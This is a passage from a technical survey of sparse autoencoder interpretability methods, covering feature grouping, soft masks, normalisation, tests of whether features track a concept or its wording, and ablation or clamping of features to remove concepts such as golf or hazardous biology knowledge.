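Another way to group features is by when they activate. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) build such groups across the layers of Gemma 2 2B from only a few prompts, such as "The capital city of China is" preceded by three examples. They take the five most active features at every token in each layer, and connect pairs of features in neighbouring layers whose activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9. They then drop features active on more than 1 percent of tokens in a large text collection. Each remaining group of connected features is a component.

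Usually only two or three components per prompt had a large effect on the output. For country facts and translation, a concept's component was defined as the features that recurred whatever the question. Questions about China's capital and its currency produced identical components for China.

The test of the components was to set the one for China to zero, amplify the one for Nigeria, and check whether the model answered questions about China as if they were about Nigeria. On country facts, whole components did better than the single feature with the largest effect.

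| What they changed | Whole components | Single top feature |
|---|---|---|
| The country | 96% | 83% |
| The question, such as capital or currency | 93% | 83% |
| Both | 90% | 75% |

A component can span nearly all the layers, while the single feature is in one, so part of the component's advantage may come from intervening in more places. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that correlation is a good way to group features.

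Country components were much more specific than verb components. Gemma originally answered every question correctly. Setting country components to zero left its accuracy on other country questions at 100 percent and lowered its accuracy on translation to 93 percent. Setting verb components to zero lowered accuracy to 73 percent on country facts, 64 percent on translation and 63 percent on other verb questions. Some of this damage may come from reconstruction error, because Deng and colleagues replaced the model's state with the SAE's reconstruction.

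A high correlation is weak evidence on a short prompt. If two features are both active only at "China", their correlation is exactly 1, whatever they represent. The method also has no matched set, so a sport feature rare enough to pass the 1 percent limit could end up in a golf component. Deng and colleagues chose the final components partly by hand.

### Soft masks for the golf features

The researcher can make a soft mask by dividing every feature's difference of means by the largest one, 5.8, and using the results as weights. A second option is to also set any weight below 0.5 to zero.

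| Feature | Proportional to the difference | Normalised difference, cut at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A: golf terms | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| B: sports contests | 0.17 | 0 |
| C: Scottish places | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| D: the word "course" | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| E: punctuation | 0 | 0 |
| F: a rare feature | 0.01 | 1.00 |

The total activation that a mask removes from each kind of text is the sum of each feature's weight times its mean activation on that text.

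| Mask | Golf | Other sports | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, top three (A, D, C) | 10.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Binary, top four (adds B) | 19.50 | 8.80 | 0.75 |
| Proportional to the difference | 9.21 | 1.82 | 0.29 |
| Normalised difference, cut at 0.5 | 9.12 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The proportional mask removes 1.82 units from other sports, and 1.38 of them come from B, which has a weight of only 0.17 but a mean activation of 8 there. The normalised mask removes almost as much from golf as the proportional mask does, but only about a third as much from other sports.

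It also gives full weight to the rare feature F, so it needs a minimum firing rate. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) excludes features active on less than 10 percent of a concept's examples. This threshold would remove F but keep a putting feature that is active on 30 percent.

D remains a problem because it is active on "of course" as well as "golf course". It accounts for 0.43 of the 0.47 units that the normalised mask removes from unrelated text. Using the unrelated mean in the formula instead of the matched mean would lower D's weight only from 0.71 to 0.67.

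Training can also set the weights. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) starts every feature at a weight of 0.5 and adjusts the weights so that the masked features reproduce a probe's output. A penalty on the sum of the weights pushes unnecessary features towards zero. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) computes each weight as σ(θ/T), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and T is a temperature that falls during training. If θ is 0.5, the weight is 0.62 at T = 1 and 0.99 at T = 0.1, so the soft mask gradually becomes binary.

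*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, trains a binary mask that selects which feature values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The aim is to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French. A trained mask can account for features that work together, which scoring each feature separately cannot. It can also overfit to the training prompts, so testing on held-out prompts is at least as important for the mask as it is for k.

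### Three kinds of normalisation

Normalising each feature separately prevents features with large activations from getting large weights just because of their scale. Part of this scale can be arbitrary, because doubling a feature's encoder weights and offset and halving its decoder vector doubles its activation but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Zehavi and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by the length of the feature's decoder vector. This makes no difference when every decoder vector has length one, as in the golf example. Even then, features differ in how strongly they activate, and the normalised difference corrects for this by dividing by each feature's own total, which is why B drops out.

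Another option is to divide by the feature's maximum activation. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) does this to compare five features from one SAE whose descriptions all mention coffee. On this common scale, the features did not clearly specialise in different kinds of coffee terms. Dividing by the maximum inflates weak features, because a feature that peaks at 0.06 and one that peaks at 60 both reach a normalised value of 1.

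Normalising across features keeps the weights between 0 and 1. If the researcher used the raw difference of 5.8 as A's weight, an activation of 6 would become (1 − 5.8) × 6 = −28.8, whereas removing the feature would make it 0. Dividing every score by the highest one prevents this, but a single extreme score then shrinks all the other weights. If some feature had a difference of 58, A's weight would be only 0.1. To limit the effect of such outliers, the researcher can give a weight of 1 to every feature that scores above a high percentile and divide the remaining scores by the score at that percentile.

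*SAeUron* divides each feature's mean activation by the sum of all features' means on the same set, then subtracts the feature's share on the matched set from its share on the target set. *SAUCE* (2025) uses the same score to remove concepts, including golf and tennis, from models that process images and text. According to *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), which also uses the score, this normalisation stops broadly active features from dominating.

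A feature that is equally active on both sets doesn't always score zero. In the golf table, the punctuation feature E has a mean of 12 on both sets, but the totals are 31.55 for golf and 20.8 for other sports. Its shares are 38 and 58 percent, so its score is −0.20. If the researcher reversed the sets to find features for other sports, punctuation would score +0.20, the highest in the table. The score does correct for a set on which *every* feature is more active, as when one set has longer texts and the researcher adds up activations. But if only a few features change the total, the score can show a difference where there is none. The table exaggerates this effect because it has only six features, while the total for a full SAE is a sum over thousands.

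Normalising across concepts prevents a mask from looking precise just because it removes very little. The table compares a golf mask with a chess mask, again using invented figures. The size of the change is the average length of the vector Σᵢ mᵢfᵢdᵢ that the mask subtracts from the model's state on prompts about its own concept.

| Mask | Size of change | Accuracy lost on the concept | Accuracy lost on other topics |
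|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2.0 | 10 points | 2 points |
| Golf | 6.0 | 40 points | 6 points |
| Golf, weights × 0.33 | 2.0 | 8 points | 0.8 points |
| Golf, weights × 0.40 | 2.4 | 10 points | 1 point |

At full strength, the golf mask seems to do three times as much damage to other topics as the chess mask. In the third row, the two changes are the same size, and in the fourth, each mask lowers the model's score on its own concept by 10 points. The golf mask does less damage than the chess mask in both rows.

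Matching masks by the size of the change they make to the activations is easier because it needs only the stored activations, and it suits comparisons with random features. But part of a large change may lie in directions that don't affect the later layers. Matching masks by their effect on test scores is better for comparing the side effects of removing two concepts, although it requires a test for each concept. Scores for different concepts also start at different distances from chance. A model that scores 30 percent on four-choice chess questions can lose only about 5 points before it is guessing, so it is better to match the fraction of the gap between the original score and chance that each mask removes.

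Research on image models suggests that different concepts need different removal strengths. *SAEmnesia* (2025), which trains an SAE to concentrate each concept in fewer features, reports that concepts with higher feature scores needed weaker removal. In the standard SAE of *SAeUron*, the highest score for the concept "Flowers" was only 0.0166. *ESSI* sets the number of features and the removal strength for each concept.

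The steering strength with the largest effect isn't necessarily the best one to use. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, the effect of steering generally rose with strength up to a peak and then fell. For some settings, the study used a strength with a smaller effect because the one at the peak did worse on checks for side effects.

### Weights that depend on the activation

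No single weight for D can remove "golf course" and leave "of course" alone. But if the feature activates more strongly on one phrase than the other, the weight can depend on the activation. Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), the method that Fereidouni and colleagues propose, works this way. For an activation x, it estimates the probability that x came from text about the target concept:

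π(x) = p(x | target) / Σ p(x | concept)

The sum runs over the target and all other concepts. APP then multiplies the activation by 1 − π(x). It leaves an activation unchanged if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the target mean, because the estimates are unreliable there.

Suppose D's activations are normally distributed, with a mean of 5 for "golf course", a mean of 2 for "of course", and a standard deviation of 1 for both. An activation of 5 almost certainly comes from "golf course", so APP reduces it to about 0.05. An activation of 2 is outside the range and stays as it is. An activation of 3.5 is equally likely under both distributions, so APP halves it.

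The formula treats all concepts as equally common. If only 1 percent of the uses of "course" were about golf, an activation of 3.5 would have a 1 percent chance of coming from golf, not 50 percent. APP would then weaken many harmless uses.

Fereidouni and colleagues tested APP on five classification tasks, including parts of speech, news topics and named entities. They compared it with AURA, which gives each feature one soft weight based on its ROC-AUC, and with full masking, which zeroes the features most active for the concept. The table shows results for an SAE with 65,000 features in Gemma 2 2B. The first number in each cell is the fall in accuracy on the target class minus the average fall on the other classes, in percentage points. The second is the rise in perplexity, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting text.

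| Method | Parts of speech | News topics | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| APP | 30.2 / 0.34 | 60.1 / 0.23 | 50.7 / 0.16 |
| AURA | 40.6 / 0.36 | 57.7 / 0.59 | 51.9 / 0.36 |
| Full masking | 0.0 / 1.71 | 60.2 / 4.76 | 38.2 / 3.05 |

Full masking scored zero on parts of speech because it lowered accuracy by 67.6 points on both the target class and the others. On news topics, it lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer almost equally for all classes, even though it looks as selective as APP.

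In Gemma, APP raised perplexity the least in all 25 combinations of task and representation (four SAEs and the model's own neurons). AURA had the best accuracy difference in 14 of them, and APP came first or second in 23. Results were similar for a DeepSeek-R1 model based on Llama 8B. The one large exception was parts of speech with an SAE, where APP raised perplexity by 7.1 and AURA by 2.5.

These results favour APP and AURA over full masking, but they don't show that soft weights are better than binary ones. Full masking chose features by their activation on the target class alone, so it could include features shared with other classes, while APP and AURA took those classes into account. A binary mask chosen by contrasting the classes would have been a fairer comparison. The edits also affected only the token where the model gives its answer, just before the output, so they could change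 its choice of label but not how it processed the earlier text.

### Measuring the overlap between two masks

Jaccard similarity is again the usual measure of overlap between two binary masks, but it is misleading when the masks differ in size. If a sports mask of 100 features contains all 10 features of a golf mask, the similarity is only 0.1, although the sports mask would remove every golf feature. The researcher should also report the share of the smaller mask's features that are in the larger one.

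For soft masks, the researcher can add up the smaller of the two weights for every feature and divide by the sum of the larger ones:

overlap = Σᵢ min(mᵢ, nᵢ) / Σᵢ max(mᵢ, nᵢ)

Suppose a mask for Scotland gives C a weight of 1 and a castle feature a weight of 0.9. It shares only C with the proportional golf mask, where C's weight is 0.24. Without F, the overlap is 0.24/3.5, or 0.07. If both masks were binary, the overlap would be 1/5, or 0.2, because C would count in full.

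The overlap between two sets of top features depends on k, the number of features selected for each. *Decodability is Not Causality* compared two rankings of the same features and found that short lists from the top of each shared ten to a hundred or more times as many features as expected by chance. As the lists grew towards the whole dictionary, the observed and chance overlap both approached 1. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) therefore repeats its comparison for several values of k. It also finds that texts from the same domain share the most top features in the middle layers, so masks being compared should come from the same layer.

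The selection rule also affects how much the masks for different concepts overlap. Fereidouni and colleagues took the 80 features with the highest mean activation for each of four parts of speech. In an SAE with 16,000 features, about 18 percent of the features on any of the lists were on all four, compared with about 38 percent for the model's own neurons. Such lists can include features that are active on all text, like the punctuation feature E. A contrastive score would exclude those features, so masks based on it should overlap less.

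A high overlap doesn't necessarily mean two concepts are closely related. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that the Jaccard similarity of active features closely followed the similarity of the model's internal states, but only weakly matched people's judgements of how typical something is of its category. If the golf and tennis prompts use similar sentences, the overlap may partly come from the sentences rather than the sports.

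Two masks with no features in common can still affect each other, because decoder directions are not always at right angles. If a golf feature and a tennis feature have a cosine similarity of 0.5, removing the golf feature when its activation is 6 also shifts the model's state by 3 units against the tennis direction. To detect this, the researcher can average the vectors each mask subtracts and calculate the cosine similarity between the two averages.

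## Testing whether the features follow the concept or its wording

Suppose all 100 golf prompts contain the word "golf" and none of the matched prompts do. A feature for the string "golf" is then active on every golf prompt and no matched prompt, so its firing-rate difference is 1, its ROC-AUC is 1 and its mutual information is 1 bit. A feature for the sport itself could get the same scores. Telling the two features apart requires texts that use the word without being about the sport, or that are about the sport without using the word. Adding more prompts of the same kind or shuffling the labels would not separate them.

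Ma, Liang and colleagues built such texts for reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. Language models writing out their reasoning use words like "wait" and phrases like "let us consider" far more often than ordinary authors do, so features for these phrases separate reasoning from other text very well. Ma, Liang and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature, and contrastive selection tests only the first. The feature must be active on reasoning and much less active on other text. It must also stay inactive on other text that contains typical reasoning phrases, and stay active when a paraphrase changes the wording of reasoning but keeps the logic.

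### Injecting words into other text

The reasoning texts came from s1K, which has worked solutions to 1,000 hard mathematics problems, and General Inquiry, which has about 6,000 questions from many fields with the reasoning written out. The non-reasoning texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. In each configuration, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the highest Cohen's d. The 22 configurations included 14 main ones, six on additional models, and two repeats with other ranking scores.

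For each candidate feature, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most strongly in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into 64-token passages of non-reasoning text, for example three single tokens at the start, and measured how much the feature's activation rose. They tried eight ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by the one with the largest effect:

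| Class | Cohen's d, with against without the words |
|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant |

If the activations follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means that a passage with the words activates the feature more strongly than one without them in 71 percent of comparisons. A d of 0.2 means 56 percent, and no effect would mean 50 percent. The next table therefore separates large effects from effects of any size.

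| Model, layer | s1K: large | s1K: any | General Inquiry: large | General Inquiry: any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 17 | 54% | 79% | 47% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 22 | 23% | 45% | 33% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 27 | 38% | 75% | 29% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 17 | 58% | 90% | 46% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 22 | 63% | 90% | 47% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 27 | 66% | 89% | 39% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama 8B), 19 | 46% | 77% | 25% | 59% |
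| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 | 37% | 83% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 21 | 8% | 46% | 6% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 13 | 2% | 56% | 1% | 43% |

The main result of Ma and colleagues is that injection activates 45 to 90 percent of the candidates. That range includes effects of any size and covers the 14 main configurations (the first seven rows). Across all 22 configurations, the range is 43 to 96 percent, with the highest values from the two repeats. Large effects are much less common, accounting for 44 percent of candidates on average in the main configurations and for a majority in only four of them. They are rare in the two Gemma 2 models.

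Even a significant effect may leave a feature well below its usual activation. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B on s1K, injection raised the candidate features' mean activation from 417 to 550, which Ma and colleagues describe as parity with the 558 reached on real reasoning. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 on real reasoning. A few very strong features probably dominate the mean.

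The choice of prompts probably explains part of the result. Mathematical solutions differ from general web text in subject, vocabulary and style as well as in reasoning, so many features could rank highly because of those other differences. Comparing the solutions with matched mathematical texts that state results without the working would have excluded some of these features. The candidate features also depended heavily on which collection was used. In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features for s1K and for General Inquiry had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.06 to 0.19.

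### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Features that passed the injection test could still depend on a sentence pattern or a style. For up to 20 of these features per configuration, Ma and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples:

1. Gemini sees the feature's most activating tokens and passages, and proposes what the feature detects.
2. It writes five texts that fit this description but contain no reasoning. One counts as a false positive if it activates the feature at more than half of its maximum on the reasoning texts.
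3. It paraphrases five strongly activating passages and keeps their reasoning. One counts as a false negative if the activation falls below 5 percent of that maximum.
4. It repeats this for up to ten rounds, or until it has three of each, then classifies the feature.

Gemini classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations as genuine reasoning features, and none of the 126 from the others. One feature was active on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to", which is common in solutions to arithmetic problems. It was just as active when the speaker needed to wipe crumbs off a table. A correct solution to a problem about lost stamps didn't use the phrase, and the feature was inactive on it.

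This is strong evidence about that feature, but the overall result of zero out of 248 is weaker evidence. The procedure allows up to 50 attempts to find three failures of each kind, so it can show that exceptions exist but doesn't measure how common they are. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic script feature, which missed the prefix "al-" in several places, might also fail such a search. Ma and colleagues tested only candidate reasoning features, so we don't know how often a good feature for a simpler concept would pass. Some of the false positives are also debatable. In one, a person assembling a bookshelf works out which board goes at the bottom, which is arguably reasoning.

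They also amplified the top three features in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B by twice their maximum activation and tested the model on mathematics problems (AIME 2024) and science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Test | Unchanged model | Feature 1053 amplified | Feature 0 amplified | Feature 578 amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

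Only the third feature's changes are minimal, though the paper's abstract describes them all that way. The AIME results come from 30 problems, so the first drop amounts to two answers, but the fall from 37.9 to 13.6 percent on GPQA is large. That fall doesn't show that feature 1053 represents reasoning, because pushing the model's state equally far in a random direction might do similar damage, and the study doesn't report testing this.

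### Why sparsity might favour a stable word

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect features for words. They describe the model's state on a reasoning text as a sum of two parts:

h = a v₁ + b g

The direction v₁ stands for a fixed cue, such as "wait", and a is its strength. The random vector g stands for everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, and b sets its size. The dictionary has one feature for each of the k directions, so it could represent h perfectly.

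The sparsity penalty prevents this. With a penalty of λ times the sum of the activations' sizes, the best code moves each coordinate of h towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. The cue is one large coordinate, so it loses only λ/2. The varied part consists of many small coordinates, most of which disappear. The expected squared size of what remains of it is at most:

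b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

Suppose a and b are both 1, λ is 0.4, and the varied part covers 100 directions. The cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.8, so 64 percent of its squared size remains. The other coordinates are typically about 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2. Here u is 2, and at most 5 percent of the varied part's squared size remains. With 400 directions, less than 0.01 percent remains.

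The theorem assumes that all directions are at right angles, but those of a real dictionary overlap. It also assumes an ideal decoding step that finds the best code for every vector. In practice, the encoder computes its code in a single pass, and training also shapes the dictionary. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, not as an account of how SAEs train.

The most important assumption is the Gaussian model of the varied part, g. Because g averages to zero, the cue is the only thing all the reasoning texts share in this model. If they also shared another direction, such as one for abandoning a failed plan, it would survive the penalty as easily as "wait" does. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect features for whatever is constant across the texts, which could be a meaning or a word.

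Their bound for SAEs that keep only the K largest activations is also weak at realistic settings. It limits the surviving share of the varied part to K/(k − 1) × (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2). With 59 active features and 1,000 directions, this limit is 1.01, which excludes nothing because a share can't exceed 1.

### What a failed test leaves open

Ma and colleagues say that their results don't rule out reasoning features in SAEs. They tested single features from a contrastive ranking, but a feature could respond to both a cue and the reasoning, or many features could represent the reasoning together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes how a group of features could represent one concept. If the concept occupies a curved region of the model's state space, each feature may cover only part of that region, and the features can be interpreted only as a group. Each feature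 could then fail the tests when tested alone.

In a later study, *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a feature that follows one kind of reasoning fairly well. They trained SAEs on the average state over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and compared them with two SAEs trained on single tokens. One of their concepts was backtracking, which means revising a choice after meeting an obstacle. They used 400 passages to select one feature per SAE and held out another 100. A language model wrote two versions of each held-out passage, one that kept the backtracking without the cue words and one that kept the cue words without the backtracking.

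The best chunk-level feature detected 66 percent of the passages without cue words, while the features from both token-level SAEs detected under 5 percent. The comparison favours the chunk-level SAEs, because Wang and colleagues built the test passages to exclude the words that activated the token-level features. It still shows that an SAE feature can detect backtracking without its usual words, and that the type of SAE matters.

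A feature can also become inactive on a paraphrase without depending on the original words. In SAEs that keep only the k highest-scoring features at each token, a feature can drop out because other features score higher. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often features in GPT-2 stayed active under paraphrase. For rare features, the rate fell from 65 percent at k = 32 to 50 percent at k = 128, even though reconstruction improved. In one SAE, the features closest to the cut-off dropped out 94 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those furthest above it. Researchers should therefore check an inactive feature's pre-cut-off score before concluding that it follows a word.

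### Whether the result carries over to golf

Inserting a concept's typical words into unrelated text is a much weaker test for a concrete topic such as golf than for reasoning. Reasoning has no vocabulary of its own. People and models habitually use phrases such as "wait" and "first, I need to" when they explain their thinking, but the same reasoning can be written without them. Golf terms are part of the topic itself, since knowing what a birdie is counts as knowledge of golf. If the researcher inserts "birdie", "fairway" and "putt" into a recipe and a feature becomes active, the feature may be responding correctly to a recipe that now mentions golf.

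The theoretical argument also seems less of a threat for golf. Golf texts probably share a setting, equipment and a way of keeping score as well as single words, and an SAE could represent such a stable topic as easily as a cue. This is a guess, because Ma and colleagues tested only reasoning. The concern with golf is narrower. A feature may follow a word that golf shares with other subjects, or the mask may miss golf in texts that avoid the usual words.

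### A protocol for golf

The researcher can test both with four new sets of about 100 prompts each.

One test uses prompts that describe golf without its vocabulary, such as "She crouched behind the ball, studied the slope and rolled it in from twelve feet." The list of words to avoid should include each feature's most activating tokens, as well as the names of places and players. The researcher should check that the language model can still name the sport, since an inactive feature is only weak evidence of dependence on wording if the model hasn't recognised golf. New prompts with ordinary golf vocabulary are a useful control, because *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that even some interpretable features are often inactive on new texts similar to those that activate them.

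**Golf words in other senses** appear in sentences such as "The bus driver joined a book club" and "The river changed course". These sentences must be new if the matched set already contained some of this kind. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) similarly tests whether the most active feature at a word changes when the word's meaning changes.

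Chinese is a better choice than French for testing golf features with translated prompts, because it has its own words for most golf terms, while French golfers also say "green", "birdie" and "bunker". It is normal for some features to stop responding after translation, as *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) found that the top features for a task overlap only partly between languages. Activity in both languages also doesn't prove that a feature has the same effect in both. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) found 22 translation features in Gemma 3 that recurred across four settings, but only one had consistent effects when amplified or removed.

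Testing on new templates, such as rules questions, advertisements and conversations about golf, can expose features that respond to the style of sports reports rather than to golf. It can also reveal differences between the prompt sets that no word list would catch. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), features that separated good reasoning from bad mostly tracked whether the solution was complete. Likewise, if the golf reports all end with a result and the tennis reports stop mid-match, a feature for finished stories would look like a golf feature.

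The table gives invented results for the three features in the earlier binary mask and for the putting feature. Each value is the feature's maximum activation on each prompt, averaged over the prompts. The table omits the test with new templates because none of the four features changes much in it.

| Feature | Original golf prompts | Without golf vocabulary | Golf words in other senses | In Chinese |
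|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: golf terms | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| Putting | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| C: Scottish places | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| D: the word "course" | 3.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Feature A follows the sport despite its label, so it keeps its full weight. The putting feature follows the word "putt". It can stay in the mask, since the word has hardly any use outside golf and removing the feature should do little harm elsewhere. But the mask has no feature specific to putting that is active when a text describes it in other words. The researcher should first check that the putting feature didn't fall just below the cut-off on those texts, then look for another feature that is active on them.

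Feature C passes the translation test because the Chinese text still mentions St Andrews, which is in Scotland. It fails on prompts that mention Scottish places without golf, so the researcher should remove it from the mask. Feature D responds to a word with many other uses, so the researcher should remove it too, unless they use a weight that depends on its activation. They should also remove any feature that is inactive on new templates but active on non-golf text in the old ones.

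The researcher should then repeat the tests on the mask as a whole, because one feature may cover what another misses. The binary mask of A, C and D removes 10.5 units of activation from the original golf prompts, 4.5 from golf prompts reworded without golf vocabulary, and 3.0 from prompts that aren't about golf. A mask of A and the putting feature removes 7.8, 4.3 and 0.5 units, respectively. This second mask removes almost as much from the reworded golf prompts because C and D were hardly active on them.

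## Removing the selected features

To remove a feature, the researcher chooses a replacement value cᵢ and moves the feature's activation towards it. The mask weight mᵢ sets how far it moves. The edited state is:

x′ = x − Σᵢ mᵢ (fᵢ − cᵢ) dᵢ

With a weight of 1, the activation becomes exactly the replacement value cᵢ. Setting cᵢ to 0 is called zero ablation, setting it to the feature's average activation on some reference text is mean ablation, and setting it to a negative number is negative clamping. The table shows how far each edit moves the state along the golf feature's decoder direction, using an average activation of 0.1 and a clamp value of −20.

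| Edit | Strong activation (6) | Stray activation (0.2) | Inactive (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Mean ablation | −5.9 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Negative clamping | −26 | −20.2 | −20 |

Mean ablation differs most from zero ablation for features that the target concept shares with related concepts. If a sport feature has an activation of 9 in a golf report and averages 8 in reports on other sports, zero ablation lowers it by 9 and mean ablation by only 1. The average must come from text without golf, since otherwise the replacement value would include some golf-related activation.

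Negative clamping treats strong and weak activations almost alike. Zero ablation moves the state 30 times as far at "putt" as at the stray activation in a recipe, but with clamping the ratio is only 1.3. So how often a feature is active on other text matters more than how strongly. The formula would also subtract 20 units at every token where the feature is inactive, so Farrell and colleagues edit only the tokens where it is active.

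### Why not to substitute the reconstruction

The formula changes x directly and leaves the reconstruction error ε(x) unchanged. The alternative is to change the activations inside the SAE and pass its reconstruction on to the next layer. For the same features and values, this gives x′ − ε(x), so the model also loses everything the SAE did not reconstruct.

That loss can be large. When Farrell and colleagues replaced the state of Gemma 2 2B with an SAE's reconstruction, without removing any feature, the prediction loss on web text rose by 0.86 in the base model and 0.89 in the chat model. If they measured loss in the usual natural-log units, an increase of 0.89 multiplies perplexity by about 2.4. Zehavi and colleagues also found that substitution alone harmed the model on text where they wanted to preserve its performance, so they always edit the original state.

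### Clamping one biology feature

Farrell and colleagues reported the first detailed results on negative clamping. They tested the evolution and adaptation feature described earlier, from layer 9 of an 18-layer Gemma model, on a question about antibiotic resistance in captive bats whose correct answer was A.

| Clamped value | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | A, with a probability above 0.99 |
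| 0 to −5 | almost no change |
| −10 to −15 | A becomes less likely and C more likely |
| about −18 to −20 | C, with a probability above 0.99 |

Zero ablation had no effect, although the feature was active mainly on the text of the correct answer. Clamping the feature to negative values did switch the answer, and added very little loss on web text up to that point. Accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall until the clamp went below −30. Clamping randomly chosen features that were also active on the prompt either had no effect on the answer or changed it only with large side effects.

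After the edit, the model became confident in a different, wrong answer rather than guessing. Farrell and colleagues tested all 24 orderings of the four options, and the edit made the model fail on 19 of them. With other features and questions, the number of failures ranged from 2 to 24. A model that was only guessing would be right on about 6 of the 24.

Multiple-choice scores can also overstate how much knowledge there was to remove. Farrell and colleagues kept only the 172 hazardous-biology questions that the model answered correctly in every order of the answer options. On 39 of them, the model still chose the right option in every order when the researchers left out the question. The options themselves contain clues. For example, the longest option is correct for 42 percent of the full set. Removing all the model's biology knowledge might therefore leave some of these answers unchanged.

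Farrell and colleagues then clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in Gemma 2 2B and compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU fine-tunes a few layers to disrupt the model's internal states on hazardous text while keeping its states on ordinary text close to the original. Both methods could lower accuracy on the hazardous questions by similar amounts. Clamping reduced accuracy more on unrelated questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, but it seemed to increase loss on web text less. Clamping 10 features increased that loss less than clamping 20 or 50. They concluded that clamping's side effects were similar to RMU's or larger, and that either the SAEs or the interventions would have to improve.

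The researchers also tried multiplying activations by a negative number instead of clamping them. Clamping had fewer side effects at similar levels of removal, especially with several features. This may be because multiplication makes very large changes where a feature is strongest, even though it makes only small changes where activations are weak.

### Removal or disturbance

Zero ablation removes everything a feature contributes. If zero ablation has no effect but clamping to −20 does, the effect must come from the negative contribution the clamp adds. The clamp may cancel related features. Suppose another biology feature has an activation of 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the clamped one. It contributes 5 units along the clamped feature's direction, which zero ablation leaves in place and clamping to −5 cancels. Or it may be that a large change to the activations in almost any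 direction would disrupt the model. The feature's encoder would then serve only to detect biology, and its decoder direction would hardly matter.

Farrell and colleagues tested this by using the selected SAE features to decide where to intervene, but clamping randomly chosen features at those tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, removal became much weaker and the added loss rose, so the selected features' directions mattered. In the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well.

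The second result fits the disturbance explanation. It doesn't show that the two models store biology differently, because the experiments also used different SAEs, layers (3 and 9) and ways of selecting features. The safest conclusion is that every study that clamps features needs a random-direction control. If random directions lower the golf score as much as the golf features do, the intervention is only detecting golf and then disrupting the model. That may stop a chatbot from discussing golf, but it isn't evidence that the selected features carry the model's knowledge of the sport.

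RMU may also work partly by disruption. After RMU, the older Gemma model answered "A" to 62 percent of the questions, up from 25 percent. Farrell and colleagues also cite Arditi and Chughtai, who recovered a significant fraction of the knowledge by projecting a single direction out of the model's states.

### A gate for the whole prompt

Clamping does most of its harm through stray activations, so Muhamed and colleagues added a gate. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails (DSG), first calculates the share of a prompt's tokens on which at least one selected feature is active:

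ρ(x) = (tokens with an active selected feature) / (all tokens)

If ρ is above a threshold, DSG clamps all the selected features at every token, including tokens where they were inactive. Otherwise it changes nothing. In the main experiments, the threshold is the 95th percentile of ρ on Wikipedia text, so DSG clamps the features on about 5 percent of those passages.

Suppose the threshold for golf is 12 percent. A 20-token recipe in which the "green" feature is active on one token has a ρ of 5 percent, so the clamp does not apply. A golf report of the same length with five active tokens has a ρ of 25 percent, which triggers the clamp. The gate can fail when a prompt is very short or very long. One stray activation in a five-token prompt produces a ρ of 20 percent and triggers the clamp, while a 1,000-token article with 60 golf tokens in one paragraph has a ρ of 6 percent, so its golf features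 are not clamped.

Muhamed and colleagues prove that no other gate with the same false-alarm rate catches more target prompts, provided that the odds of a text belonging to the target depend only on ρ and never fall as ρ rises. This assumption is strong because it implies that two texts with the same ρ are equally likely to concern golf, even if the golf feature is active in one and the "green" feature in the other.

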